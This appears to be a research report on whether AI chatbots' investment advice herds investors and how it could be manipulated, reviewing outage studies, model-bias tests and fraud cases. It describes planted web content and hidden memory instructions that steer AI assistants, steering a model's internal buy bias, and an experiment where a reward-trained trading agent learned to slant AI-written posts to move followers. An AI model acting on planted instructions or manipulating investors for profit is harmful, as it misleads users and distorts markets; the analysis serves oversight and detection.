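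Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour AI itself. They asked 11 LLMs without web search, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for ranked lists of five recommendations. The investment part had five questions, each worded five ways, about the best sectors, asset classes, themes, portfolio strategies and long-term investments. AI appeared in 41% of the 275 investment lists (95% confidence interval 29% to 55%) and was usually first when it did. That share depends on the mix of questions, since "AI" is hardly a natural answer to a question about asset classes. Every question asked for the best or most promising options at present, a wording that seems to raise the rate.

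Trabelsi and colleagues describe this result as prominence, not bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such a list. They found better evidence of bias by asking questions with known answers. They asked the models to estimate salaries from job details, then changed only the job title to an AI-related one. The estimates rose by 10%, but actual salaries in the matched jobs were only 2.7% higher. In a broader comparison of matched jobs, all 11 models overestimated AI salaries by more than other salaries. These tests covered salaries, not share prices, but if the models overrate AI companies in the same way, consulting several chatbots would not cancel the error.

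### A live record of three models

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) provides non-experimental evidence. From 17 February to 24 November 2026, Zhang's system collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology. The list grew from 15 stocks to 24. When all three models made a call on the same stock on the same day, all three calls were buys 97.0% of the time if the Nasdaq-100 index had not fallen over roughly the previous month, and 95.6% of the time if it had.

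Zhang counted a "buy" as correct if the price rose over roughly the next month, and a "sell" as correct if it fell. On average, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.96. Averaging three independent opinions divides the variance of their error by three. If the opinions are correlated, it divides the variance only by the number of "effective voters":

effective voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × ρ) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 3 ÷ 2.92 = 1.03

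By this measure, asking all three models was hardly more useful than asking one. A majority vote of the three was right 59.9% of the time, while three independent models with the same average accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

The figure of 1.03 adds little to the 97%, because models that all recommend buying a stock are all right if it rises and all wrong if it falls, whatever their reasons. Three programs that only printed "buy" would have an error correlation of 1 and count as exactly one voter. Cohen's kappa, which allows for how often each model recommends buying anyway, puts agreement lower, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this estimate depends on only a handful of sell recommendations.

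The 97% also excludes every case where a model recommended "hold". All three models made a buy or sell call on the same stock and day only 189 times, although Claude made 1,109 such calls. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of its calls, compared with 8.5% for Gemini and 1.8% for Claude. Most of DeepSeek's 205 sell calls don't count as disagreements because at least one other model made no buy or sell call. DeepSeek's calls also varied more with the market. Its share of buys was 82% in calm markets and 68% after a fall, while Claude's stayed at 98% or more.

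One person wrote the prompts and chose the stocks, and LLMs tend to favour large technology companies, so the record can't show how the same models would treat an obscure manufacturer. Zhang cites Kim and colleagues, who measured more than 300 LLMs and found that their errors were substantially correlated, most of all among the larger and more accurate models. That finding is about LLMs in general, but it makes it less likely that the agreement in Zhang's record is only a result of one set of prompts.

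### What could spread the answers out

Real users mention their age, savings and plans, which might lead to more varied advice. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested this with 1,000 invented clients. Four OpenAI models built each client a portfolio from the same menu of 20 investment products. In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57–88% of the weight in predicting the allocation. Income had little influence. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, weighted the client's details more evenly. Personal details therefore separate users mainly into a few groups, with shares for people who call themselves aggressive and bonds for those who call themselves conservative.

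Web search made three of the four models give different clients more similar advice. With GPT-5.4, the average similarity between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. That means two typical clients had roughly 53% of their money in the same products without search and 60% with it. Ross and Lo suggest that searching draws the models towards a common set of current products.

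People's inconsistency adds some variety to the recommendations. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) used 77,014 model replies to measure how advice changes when real people answer the same question about risk differently on a second occasion. One person can get very different recommendations on two days. The paper cites earlier research in which LLM advice responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers' advice did. Random changes in people's answers cancel out across a large group, but a crash could make millions of people describe themselves as cautious in the same week. Because the models are so sensitive to these answers, they would then steer all of those people out of shares at the same time.

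The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a test in which seven chatbots gave different advice to identical households. The scenarios covered emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and how to divide up a portfolio (Quartz, 2026), so the differences are weak evidence of which companies the chatbots would name. Regulators may also learn little from rephrasing a question, because in preliminary tests for *AI managed household portfolios*, the answers did not depend on the language or tone of the request.

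These studies suggest that personal details change how much a model recommends putting into shares more than which shares it recommends. The evidence on which shares it recommends is thin, because Ross and Lo used a fixed menu of options and the studies of stock picks included few personal details.

### What a shared lean can do to prices

Suppose 500,000 people a day ask an honest chatbot for investment ideas. It names Microsoft in 80% of its answers, close to GPT-4o's rate in Zhi and colleagues' test, and 5% of the people who get that answer buy $1,000 of the stock. That adds $20 million of buying a day. If Microsoft trades like the giant stock in the earlier example, at $20 billion a day, the square-root rule predicts a rise of about 0.06%. Suppose the chatbot also names a smaller chip supplier in 10% of its answers, and that stock trades $200 million a day with a volatility of 4%. The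 buying is only $2.5 million, but the predicted rise is about 0.45%, about seven times Microsoft's.

So the companies that LLMs recommend most are the ones best able to absorb the money without a large change in price. Honest herding is more likely to affect the prices of mid-sized companies further down the list, in a sector the models favour. The effect could also reinforce itself. Zhi and colleagues suggest that investment raises a company's visibility, which leads LLMs to recommend it more. If media attention drives the recommendations, a price rise that makes the news could lead to more recommendations and more buyers.

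The models' shared reluctance to say "sell" adds to this, because some people who would have sold keep their shares, leaving fewer sellers to meet the new buying. Those people may sell later if the models change their answers together. The models won't necessarily all change at once, as DeepSeek's sell recommendations show. But an operator that replaces one model with another could change the stocks recommended to millions of users on the same day, unintentionally moving buyers from some stocks to others.

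## What studies show about AI's effect on trading and prices

All the estimates so far depend on an assumed share of users who act on an AI's answer. Measuring the effect in real markets is difficult because people who use AI differ from people who don't. They are younger, for example, so if they also trade more, the AI may not be the reason. Comparing markets before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 doesn't solve the problem, because interest rates and much else changed over that period.

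When ChatGPT goes down, all its users lose it at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the stock market. Researchers can therefore estimate AI's effect on trading by comparing trading while an AI service is down with trading at similar times when it works. This comparison may understate the effect, because some users switch to another chatbot or trade on an answer they got before the outage. But some users may only delay their trades, and a study that looks only at the outage itself would overstate the effect by counting those trades as lost.

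### Picking out private investors' trades

The public record of US trading gives the price, size and time of every trade but doesn't name the trader. In *Tracking Retail Investor Activity*, Boehmer, Jones and colleagues (2021) used prices to identify retail investors' trades. Brokers send most retail orders to market makers, who fill them away from the exchanges and often improve on the quoted price by a fraction of a cent. If the best quoted prices are $20.04 for someone selling and $20.05 for someone buying, a retail investor might sell at $20.042 or buy at $20.048. The method assumes that institutions' orders don't execute at such prices, so it counts an off-exchange trade slightly below a whole cent as a retail purchase and one slightly above as a retail sale.

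In *A (Sub)penny for Your Thoughts*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the method by placing 85,000 trades through six brokerage accounts. It recognised only 35% of the trades, and confused purchases with sales in 28% of those. For 30% of stocks, its measure of net buying was uninformative.

The method is likely to confuse purchases with sales when the quoted prices are far apart. If they are $20.00 and $20.10, a market maker might fill a purchase at $20.062, which the method would classify as a sale. Barber and colleagues instead compare the price with the midpoint of the quotes, here $20.05, and count anything above it as a purchase. This corrects misclassified trades but doesn't find any of the missing ones. Using market makers' own records, Battalio, Jennings and colleagues found in *Identifying Market Maker Trades* that the original method identifies less than a third of retail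 trades. It also wrongly includes many institutional trades, because these sometimes execute at fractions of a cent too.

Missed trades do little harm to an outage study if the method misses the same share of trades during an outage as at other times. Mistaking purchases for sales, or the reverse, is more serious. If 100 private investors all buy and the method gets the direction wrong for 28% of them, it counts 72 purchases and 28 sales, or net buying of 44 instead of 100. Studies that use the original method are therefore better at measuring how much private investors trade than at measuring their net buying, which is what moves prices.

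### Eight outages in 2023

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight major ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that the outages lasted between 18 minutes and four hours, and that the researchers checked the news to make sure no other services had failed at the same times. Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* reports that trading volume fell by roughly 6% of its average level during the outages, while Chong's article, written for the same university, puts the fall at roughly 10%.

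Trading volume fell about 30 minutes after a ChatGPT outage began, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information before they traded. The drop was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, and for companies owned by institutions that buy and sell often. Institutions also cut their trading more than private investors did. Much of the 6% drop therefore reflects professionals using ChatGPT for their work, not AI advice to the public.

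Cheng, Lin and Zhao also found that price impact and the variance of returns fell during ChatGPT outages, and their 2024 working paper reports narrower gaps between buying and selling prices. They think this happened because investors were trading on less information. Investors who can't use ChatGPT to work through an earnings report place less informed orders, and in Kyle's model, market makers then have less reason to raise the price in response to buying.

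That would make ChatGPT good for prices in the long run, and the researchers found signs of this. They used the fall in each company's trading volume during the outages to measure how much its investors relied on AI. Companies with more AI-assisted trading had more informative prices, meaning they better reflected the state of the business. This evidence is weaker than the outage comparison because reliance on ChatGPT was not randomly assigned, so companies whose investors relied on it more may differ in other ways. Eight outages also give only a rough measure of reliance. Cheng told Lee that the gain came while relatively few people traded with ChatGPT's help, and might not last once everybody did.

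### Twenty-one outages and the argument for herding

Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, reached a much less favourable conclusion from 21 outages in 2023 and 2024. Eleven fell between February and August 2023, so the two studies probably cover many of the same outages.

The study divided each outage into five-minute windows and compared each stock's trading in a window with its trading in the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. It matched the time of day because trading is normally busier near the open and the close. For example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 p.m. on 20 March 2023 and stayed down past the market's close, which gives 40 windows. The study compared these with the same windows on 13, 14, 16 and 17 March, leaving out 15 March because ChatGPT had failed then too. The final sample covered 2,340 stocks and about 1.56 million five-minute observations.

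During outages, retail trading volume fell by 5.6% and the number of retail trades fell by 6.3%. Three indirect measures of disagreement among investors rose. Prices also moved together less. Within an industry, the strongest common movement explained 14.1% of the variation in returns during outages, compared with 20.8% at other times. Price impact fell by 15%. Volatility fell too, with the market-wide part falling most, by 27.5%, and the company-specific part by 12.1%.

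Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike. As with the matching answers in the previous section, mistakes that investors share don't cancel out, and if they cover many stocks at once, the whole market becomes more volatile. ChatGPT may also discourage trades that steady prices. Private investors tend to buy after an overnight fall and sell after a rise, and they did so more strongly during ChatGPT outages.

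Investors who trade alike may all be acting on accurate information. The study tested this by looking at later prices, since a price change based on real information should last, while an overreaction should reverse. On ordinary days, heavy retail selling was followed by lower prices over the next 15 minutes and higher prices over the next three to five days, which looks like overreaction. This pattern weakened during ChatGPT outages. The outages made less difference for companies with a lot of recent news, perhaps because ChatGPT has more to draw on and gives people more varied answers.

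### Weak points in the herding argument

The reversal after heavy selling on ordinary days is reasonably well supported. The argument also depends on the reversal weakening when ChatGPT is down, but the evidence for that is less strong. Of the seven time horizons tested for selling, six showed a difference that was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large about one time in ten. Because the horizons overlap, the six results are not independent. The evidence is stronger for the three-day difference, which became significant at the 1% level when the study isolated the part of selling that recent orders and price moves did not predict.

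Buying shows no such reversal on ordinary days. During outages, however, returns were lower over the three days after heavy retail buying, and the difference from ordinary days is significant at the 1% level. The paper's text reports no significant difference for buying, but its results table includes this one. The difference suggests that retail investors bought less wisely without ChatGPT, the opposite of what the herding argument implies. This finding matters to regulators because a scheme to push up a price depends on buying.

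The most direct measure of herding is how one-sided the orders are, and Xiaoxue He found no significant change in it during outages. Net buying fluctuated slightly more, by about 1% of its usual variability. Part of that increase may be due to the smaller number of trades, because an imbalance calculated from fewer trades varies more. The paper describes using the original fraction-of-a-cent rule to separate purchases from sales, so all of its results about direction are subject to that rule's errors.

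The three measures of disagreement are versions of trading volume, not records of opinion. They rely on the theory that people trade more when they disagree. One is a stock's retail trading minus market-wide trading. If professionals cut back more than private investors during outages, as Chong reports, this measure could rise even if nobody changed their mind.

Xiaoxue He ran a placebo test by pretending that each outage had happened a day earlier. Retail volume on those days was about 2.4% below the comparison days. That could be chance, and the paper treats the test as passed. But the 5.6% fall during real outages is only about 3.2 percentage points larger, which is less than its margin of error of nearly 5 points either way. The reversal after selling was also weaker on the placebo days, and at five days the weakening was greater than in the real outages. The fall in volume is still believable,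 mainly because Cheng, Lin and Zhao found something similar.

The 27.5% fall in market-wide volatility is the hardest result to accept, because retail trading fell by only about 6%. The estimate depends on what else was happening on the comparison days. One outage ran from 2 p.m. to the close on 26 December 2024, a quiet day after Christmas. Its comparison days included 18 December, when the Federal Reserve made an announcement at 2 p.m. and the S&P 500 fell by almost 3%. The comparison days for the outage of 20 March 2023 were in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. A robustness check in the study excludes outages that coincided with major economic announcements, but it leaves in turbulent comparison days. With only 21 outages, a few cases like these could account for much of the measured fall in volatility.

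### Informed trading or herding

The two studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest.

| | Cheng, Lin and Zhao | Xiaoxue He |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT outages | 8, in 2023 | 21, in 2023 and 2024 |
| Trading volume in outages | About 6% lower, all investors | 5.6% lower, retail investors |
| Price impact in outages | Lower | 15% lower |
| Explanation | Less informed trading | Less herding |
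| Later evidence | AI-assisted trading goes with more informative prices | Price falls after heavy retail selling partly reverse, less so in outages |

Market makers would worry less that buyers know something they don't if informed investors traded less, and they would be less likely to run out of stock if investors herded less. Either change would lower price impact, so measuring the fall in price impact can't show which explanation is right.

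Both could be right about different investors. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned risk-adjusted annual returns 3–5% higher than other hedge funds. A later version of the paper lowers this to 2–4%. Other kinds of fund gained nothing. A ChatGPT outage cuts off skilled professionals and private investors at the same time, so the market's response combines the effects on both groups.

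The balance could also change as more people use AI. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* sets out a model in which AI brings more information into prices but also makes traders' errors more alike. The added information matters more at first, but the shared errors later matter as much. In the paper's data, the gains for companies more exposed to ChatGPT peaked about 10.5 months after its release, around October 2023. All the outages that Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied came before then, as did 14 of the 21 in the herding study. Timing can therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

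To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to match an AI operator's time-stamped chat logs with the same users' brokerage records. If AI advice makes trading better informed, its users should buy before lasting price rises. If it causes herding, people who got the same answer should trade in the same direction within hours, and the price should then drift back. Researchers can't tell the two apart from prices alone, because a reversal may have another cause.

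Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, studied 1.7 million stock-related questions that people asked one of China's largest AI platforms in the first half of 2024. Heavier use was associated with more signs of informed trading and with lower liquidity, which makes it harder to trade without moving the price. When the AI's answers about a stock were more positive, its price tended to do better that day. However, people asked more questions when the media covered a company, so the news could have affected both the answers and the price. Wu Fan, one of the researchers, said in CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets* that the AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment" and does not influence trading independently.

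WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study of whether investors traded in the direction that an AI's reading of the news would suggest. Private investors began to do so almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and the pattern weakened during ChatGPT outages. Short sellers had been trading that way for years, presumably with their own AI tools. This is the best evidence that ChatGPT affects which way private investors trade as well as how much, though the researchers inferred what the AI would say and did not see what it told investors.

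Account records provide limited evidence against the herding argument. Xiaoxue He cites a study by Even-Tov and colleagues of investors' accounts, which found that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT increased the correlation across holdings and made portfolios more volatile, but did not change their performance. Baldinger's account data showed people moving into index funds. Neither result rules out herding into a particular stock.

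### When chatbots disagree

An outage at one company may also change how much the remaining AI advice varies. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, gave six models the same news headlines from 2023 and 2024 and asked each how the stock would respond. The models often disagreed. A typical increase in disagreement (one standard deviation) was associated with 4.6% more abnormal trading volume the next day. Private investors bought and sold more, but the balance between their buying and selling hardly changed.

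High trading volume is therefore not necessarily a sign of pressure on prices, because if one chatbot recommends buying and another recommends selling, their users may simply trade with each other. Disagreement between chatbots was also associated with 0.12% lower returns over the rest of the week. That association shrank by 67% during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that differences between the models were reaching investors. This finding seems to conflict with the idea that ChatGPT mainly makes opinions more alike, although people who all use ChatGPT could agree with one another while disagreeing with people who use Gemini.

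*Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes the design of a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic. The paper covers outages from March 2023 to November 2025 at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which together account for nearly 80% of LLM use. It separates severe outages at one provider from outages at several, when users have fewer alternatives. It focuses on outages that coincide with company news and last beyond the market's close, and compares each stock's daily return with that of similar stocks. If AI helps investors absorb news, prices should respond more slowly to news that arrives during an outage, and more slowly still when several services fail together.

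### AI-written posts on investor forums

People also use AI to write public investment posts. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied posts about US companies on Seeking Alpha and WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum, from June 2022 to December 2024. Seeking Alpha's editors review every article, and its authors earn money from their work and must disclose their holdings. WallStreetBets has no review before publication.

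The researchers used a commercial detector, GPTZero, to estimate the probability that AI had written each post. The average reached 13.7% on Seeking Alpha in late 2023, before the site began discouraging AI-written articles, and 7.1% on WallStreetBets by the end of 2024. In the researchers' own test, the detector was right 98% of the time. But if AI wrote 7 of every 100 posts and the detector misclassified 2% of both AI and human posts, people would have written about one in five of the posts it flagged.

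On Seeking Alpha, stocks gained 0.35% in the week after a very positive AI-written article, and the gain did not later reverse. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed. On WallStreetBets, trading was heavier and prices were more volatile after AI-written posts, and the odds of an extreme one-day gain over the next week were 44% higher than average. Comments there also tended to take on the mood of the AI-written post, which did not happen on Seeking Alpha.

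The study can't show that AI caused any of this. AI use on WallStreetBets was about 50% higher after periods of heavy retail buying, so excitement about a stock may have led to both the posts and the price swings. The positive result for Seeking Alpha is also uncertain, because *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, found that AI-written posts did not predict later returns on either site. The contrast between the sites is still useful to regulators because it suggests that AI-written material is more likely to accompany speculation where nobody checks it before publication.

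### From an average to a single stock

None of these studies tested whether anyone had slanted the AI's answers, so they don't show manipulation. Their results are averages over many stocks, mostly from 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT had about 100 million users two months after its release and 700 million by mid-2025, so the same outage today could have a larger effect, although investors also have more alternatives to switch to.

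The averages allow a rough check on the earlier estimates. If private investors account for a fifth of the $20 million traded each day in the invented stock, they trade $4 million. If 5.6% of that depends on AI, the AI-assisted trades come to $224,000. These trades add nothing to net order flow when purchases and sales balance, but if a slanted model turned them all into purchases, the square-root rule would predict a price rise of about 0.4%. That is close to the 0.6% in the original example, which assumed that 500 users would each buy $1,000 of the stock.

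There is no comparable check for the smallest companies. The herding study excluded stocks priced below $1 and those with fewer than 500 retail trades a day, which removed more than a quarter of its original companies. The pump company, with $200,000 of trading on an ordinary day, would probably have been excluded.

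## Ways AI advice could become manipulation

AI-assisted trades in a stock would become one-sided buying, as in the last calculation, only if the AI's answers changed. The AI's operator or an employee can change them directly. An outsider can plant material for the AI to read, a company can pay for favourable mentions, and a trading system might learn to influence investors because doing so is profitable.

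### An operator or employee slants the answers

The employee in the opening example, who bought the pump company's shares before the chatbot began recommending them, would need access to the model's training, its system prompt or the sources it searches. The simplest change is to add a line to the system prompt, but any colleague who reads the prompt can see it.

Park and colleagues tested a way to shift five LLMs' choices between "buy" and "sell" without changing the prompt or retraining the models. An LLM turns each fragment of text into a large set of internal numbers. The researchers searched for a single number that strongly affected the choice, then added a fixed amount to it at every step. In all five models, larger adjustments moved the overall buy bias steadily in one direction. In four of them, the adjustment could move the model across nearly the full range from always selling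 to always buying.

Ordinary quality checks might miss this, because at moderate settings the adjustment changed scores on seven tests of general knowledge, reasoning and finance by at most 1.6 percentage points. It also affected which evidence a model looked for. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to search companies' earnings calls before deciding whether to buy. Removing its buy bias increased the emphasis on bad news by 88% in its searches and by 74% in the memos it wrote. A user who asked a slanted model for evidence might therefore get genuine passages selected to fit the slant.

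But the adjustment shifted the models' recommendations in general, rather than for a chosen stock. When the researchers removed Qwen3-8B's buy bias, its answers on the bank JPMorgan Chase and on Nvidia both switched from "buy" to "sell". Such a broad shift is little use to someone who owns shares in one pump maker. It would better suit someone betting on the whole market, but by the earlier estimate, nine million people moving $1,000 each would raise prices there by less than 0.1%. An employee promoting a single company would more likely alter the prompt, the sources or the training examples.

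Any of these changes can leave a record, such as old versions of the prompt, the login that edited it, and stored answers from before and after the change. Brokerage records would show purchases by the employee or a relative. But the operator holds all the other records, and a senior insider might be able to delete them.

### An outsider plants material

The closest documented case in finance dates from February 2025, when rumours of partnerships with the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek were pushing up Chinese share prices. Caixin's *DeepSeek Becomes Subject and Source of Market Misinformation* (2025) reports that people posted false partnership claims online, and that DeepSeek's own chatbot picked them up and repeated them. By Caixin's count, twelve companies listed in mainland China denied working with DeepSeek. Investors could also read the rumours online, so nobody knows how much of the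 buying the chatbot caused.

Outside finance, companies plant material to sell products. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes sellers of peptides, which some people take as health supplements, flooding a Reddit forum with posts to influence AI answers. In China, an exposé in March 2026 revealed that AI platforms had recommended a smart wristband that did not exist. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (北京青年报, 2026), a Beijing Youth Daily investigation, found that the trade in services that plant such material survived the exposé, which made more people aware of it. The head of an AI centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology told the newspaper that planting material is more like giving the model a doctored reference room than brainwashing it. If many pages repeat a claim and seem to come from different sources, the model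 may present it as a consensus.

Some companies try to influence the memory that an AI assistant keeps between conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 such attempts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses rather than hackers or scammers. Their web pages offered a button for summarising the page with AI, and clicking it also sent the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. One financial blog tried to become the preferred source on cryptocurrency and finance. Microsoft did not count how many attempts succeeded, and reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time. The method also reaches only people who click the button, so a great many would have to click it to move a price.

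Planted material seems to work better when the AI can find little else on the topic. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes researchers who invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but posts on other topics mostly failed, probably because the invented concept had no other pages competing with it. For the same reason, planted posts about a tiny manufacturer that few people write about may work better than posts about Apple.

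Small edits to a source can be enough to change an AI's advice. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) examined product recommendations after a real brand was swapped for a fake one in an otherwise genuine user post. However, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) points out that an AI may retrieve a planted page without changing its answer. An AI may also reject a hidden instruction and still accept made-up evidence. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) found that a single fake news article changed AI systems' forecasts. The paper cites a case from before chatbots, in which a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon appeared in the US regulator's public filing system in May 2015. Avon's shares rose 20% that day.

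An outsider profits like any other promoter, by buying before the answers change and selling afterwards, but the amounts may be small. Suppose planted pages get the pump company into 400 of the 500,000 daily answers in the earlier example, and 5% of the users who see them buy $1,000 of shares each. Those 20 buyers spend $20,000, a tenth of the stock's ordinary daily trading. If the stock's daily volatility is 4%, its price should rise by about 1.3% under the square-root rule. Someone who already held $50,000 of the shares would gain about $630 on paper, and selling them could reverse the whole rise. To make much money, the scheme would have to reach many more answers, run for weeks or accompany some other promotion.

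Planted pages leave public traces, including dates, accounts and near-identical wording, and an assistant's saved memories may still contain the instruction. Linking this evidence to an AI answer is harder. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, 陈 and 朱 (2026), two competition-law researchers at Nankai University, say that a single answer is not enough to establish that link. They suggest combining repeated tests over time with unusual citation patterns and logs of who placed the content. They also warn that deleting the original page may not end its influence, because copies can remain elsewhere.

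### Paid placement and undisclosed ties

A company that wants favourable mentions can pay either the AI's operator or a service that plants material for the AI to read. These services call their work generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation. Some of it is ordinary publicity with accurate information. *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？* (宋 and 王, 2026), a report for China's National Business Daily, says that a brand's place in an AI answer may cost about 2,000 yuan, or roughly $300. It also describes less scrupulous services that flood small websites with fake reports, experts and rankings. When 宋 and 王 asked one seller whether it had inside channels to the AI platforms, it avoided the question and talked about its big clients. Their account suggests that these services sell influence over what the AI reads, not access to the model.

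Services of this kind typically ask the AI about the client before and after their work, to prove that the brand now appears in its answers. A regulator who obtained those test results and the invoices would have unusually good evidence of intent and of whether the answers changed.

An operator could also sell mentions of a stock. *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports that ads inside chatbot answers may be hard to spot, and that many participants thought the AI had affected their decisions. That research concerned advertising, not share prices. If a company paid to have its stock recommended, the operator would earn a fee without trading, and the company's large shareholders would gain from any rise. Evidence of the scheme would then be in the operator's contracts and bank statements rather than its trading records.

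Commercial ties can also slant advice even when no one is trying to move a price. A broker's AI assistant might favour funds that pay the broker more. This could cost customers money, but it would have little effect on the price of an index fund, which follows the value of the shares it holds. Whether a hidden payment breaks the law depends on the rules covered in the next section.

### A trading system learns to influence others

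A system that makes money from trading and can also write to investors might learn that its words affect its profits. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) tested this in a simulated market that replayed real Nasdaq orders. The test covered eight well-known companies and one fund over five trading days.

Byrd added two automated traders. One, the agent, learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually favouring those that earned a reward. Its only reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. About every 30 seconds it chose two numbers, one for how many shares to buy or sell and one, from −1 to 1, for its "sentiment". It started with no information about what either number meant. The software converted the sentiment into words such as "extremely negative", and a small LLM wrote a social media post about the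 stock in that tone.

The other trader, the follower, acted about once a minute, using a sample of recent posts, most of which an LLM had written based on the real orders. A separate language model labelled each post positive, neutral or negative, and the follower traded on the overall sentiment. The follower could not learn that some posts were unreliable.

Byrd ran 180 trials in which the agent could only trade and 180 in which it could also post. The agent's average daily profit was about $533 without posting and $803 with it, a rise of 50%. Profits rose in seven of the nine securities but fell for Google, from $742 to $299, and for the software company Palantir, from a $33 profit to a $15 loss. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to set the tone of its posts so that the follower's trades would help it.

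The agent's profits varied so much that this conclusion is uncertain. In every security, the standard deviation was larger than the average profit. If the trials were independent and evenly divided among the securities, the $270 gain would have a standard error of about $200, so chance could plausibly explain it. Comparing results for the same stock on the same day might give a more precise answer, but Byrd does not report that comparison. Byrd also does not report whether the posts became more positive when the agent held more shares.

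The follower lost only about $2.50 a day more when the agent could post, so almost all of the agent's extra $270 must have come from elsewhere. The follower's orders may have moved the price, letting the agent profit by trading against the replayed orders. Those orders came from a recording, so the people who placed them could not react as they would in a live market.

Byrd also measured the results on the same hour of trading that the agent had trained on. In a separate test where the agent traded alone, its average profit was over $500 in the training hour but only $20 in a half-hour later the same day. So the 50% gain might mostly disappear in a market the agent had not seen. The LLMs that wrote the posts were tiny by today's standards, and one post contradicted itself by announcing a bet against Apple while predicting that its price would bounce. A current model would write far more convincingly,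 but human investors, unlike the follower, can learn to ignore a bad source.

Even so, the experiment shows how manipulation could arise without anyone requesting it. This requires only a reward for profit, control over some text, and an audience that trades on the text. The portfolio's owner would keep the profits, but legal responsibility is a separate question. An operator can limit the risk by keeping its trading system's rewards out of its chatbot's training. If it doesn't, regulators could look for evidence in the training records and check whether the chatbot's answers about an asset become more favourable as the portfolio holds more of it.

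### Frauds that use AI only as bait

Many frauds that mention AI don't involve slanted AI advice. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sued two platforms, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro. According to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026), the SEC alleges that hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million. In WhatsApp groups, apparent investment advisers offered AI-generated stock tips, and supposed fellow investors boasted of big gains. TSAI Pro promised profits to customers who rented its AI trading bots. The SEC says no trading took place on either platform, and that Cryptoaiml posted made-up profits in clients' accounts.

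An earlier SEC case, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *SEC Charges Crypto Firms in $14m Investment Scam*, followed much the same pattern. Both schemes used AI as a sales pitch to steal money. The money never reached a stock exchange, so it could not move share prices, and regulators would not find it by searching trading records for unusual buying. Other WhatsApp groups may have moved prices, since Claims Journal also notes reports that apparent schemes of this kind have caused volatile trading in the smallest public companies.

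Manipulators also use AI to write ordinary rumours. OECD's *Investor Fined for Using AI to Spread False Market Information* (2026) describes a Chinese investor, Sun Zheyuan, who published false AI-written articles about soda ash production and profited from trading soda ash futures, which are contracts to buy or sell it later at an agreed price. Regulators fined Sun 485,000 yuan. South China Morning Post's *Chinese artificial intelligence firm iFlytek blames chatbot-generated article* reports an earlier case, in which the Chinese technology company blamed a chatbot-written article after its shares fell more than 9% during one day. The shares recovered more than half of the loss by the close. A fake AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon set off $500 billion in stock market losses within minutes, according to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*.

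In these cases people reacted to the false material, not to an AI's recommendation. But a chatbot that searches the web might find the same fake article and repeat its claims to investors who would never have visited the page.

### Which routes are most plausible now

Planting material for chatbots to pick up is the most plausible route today. It is cheap, needs no inside access, and has already changed chatbots' answers about products and company news. It may not earn enough on its own to be worthwhile, so it is more likely to be part of a wider promotion that uses the same fake articles to persuade both chatbots and human readers. Paid placement overlaps with this, because a stock promoter could hire a service that already plants such material to promote wristbands.

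Learned influence is less likely for now because it requires a system that both trades and reaches many investors, with a reward that connects the two. An AI agent with a funded brokerage account and a social media login could trade and post, like the agent in Byrd's experiment. It would still need followers, and it would need to learn from its trading profits.

A large operator is unlikely to attempt manipulation because it has so much to lose. In the earlier example, a 2% rise on a $200,000 holding was worth at most $4,000. Even a thousand times that would not justify risking the trust of millions of users, and the operator would also need its staff to keep quiet. Larger trades in bigger companies could earn more, but moving those prices would take far more buying and attract more attention.

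The same reasoning is less reassuring about a single employee, who would keep the profit while the company suffered most of the damage to its reputation. It hardly applies to a small, unknown operator, which could attract users with a free stock-picking chatbot, slant its answers for a few weeks and start again under another name.

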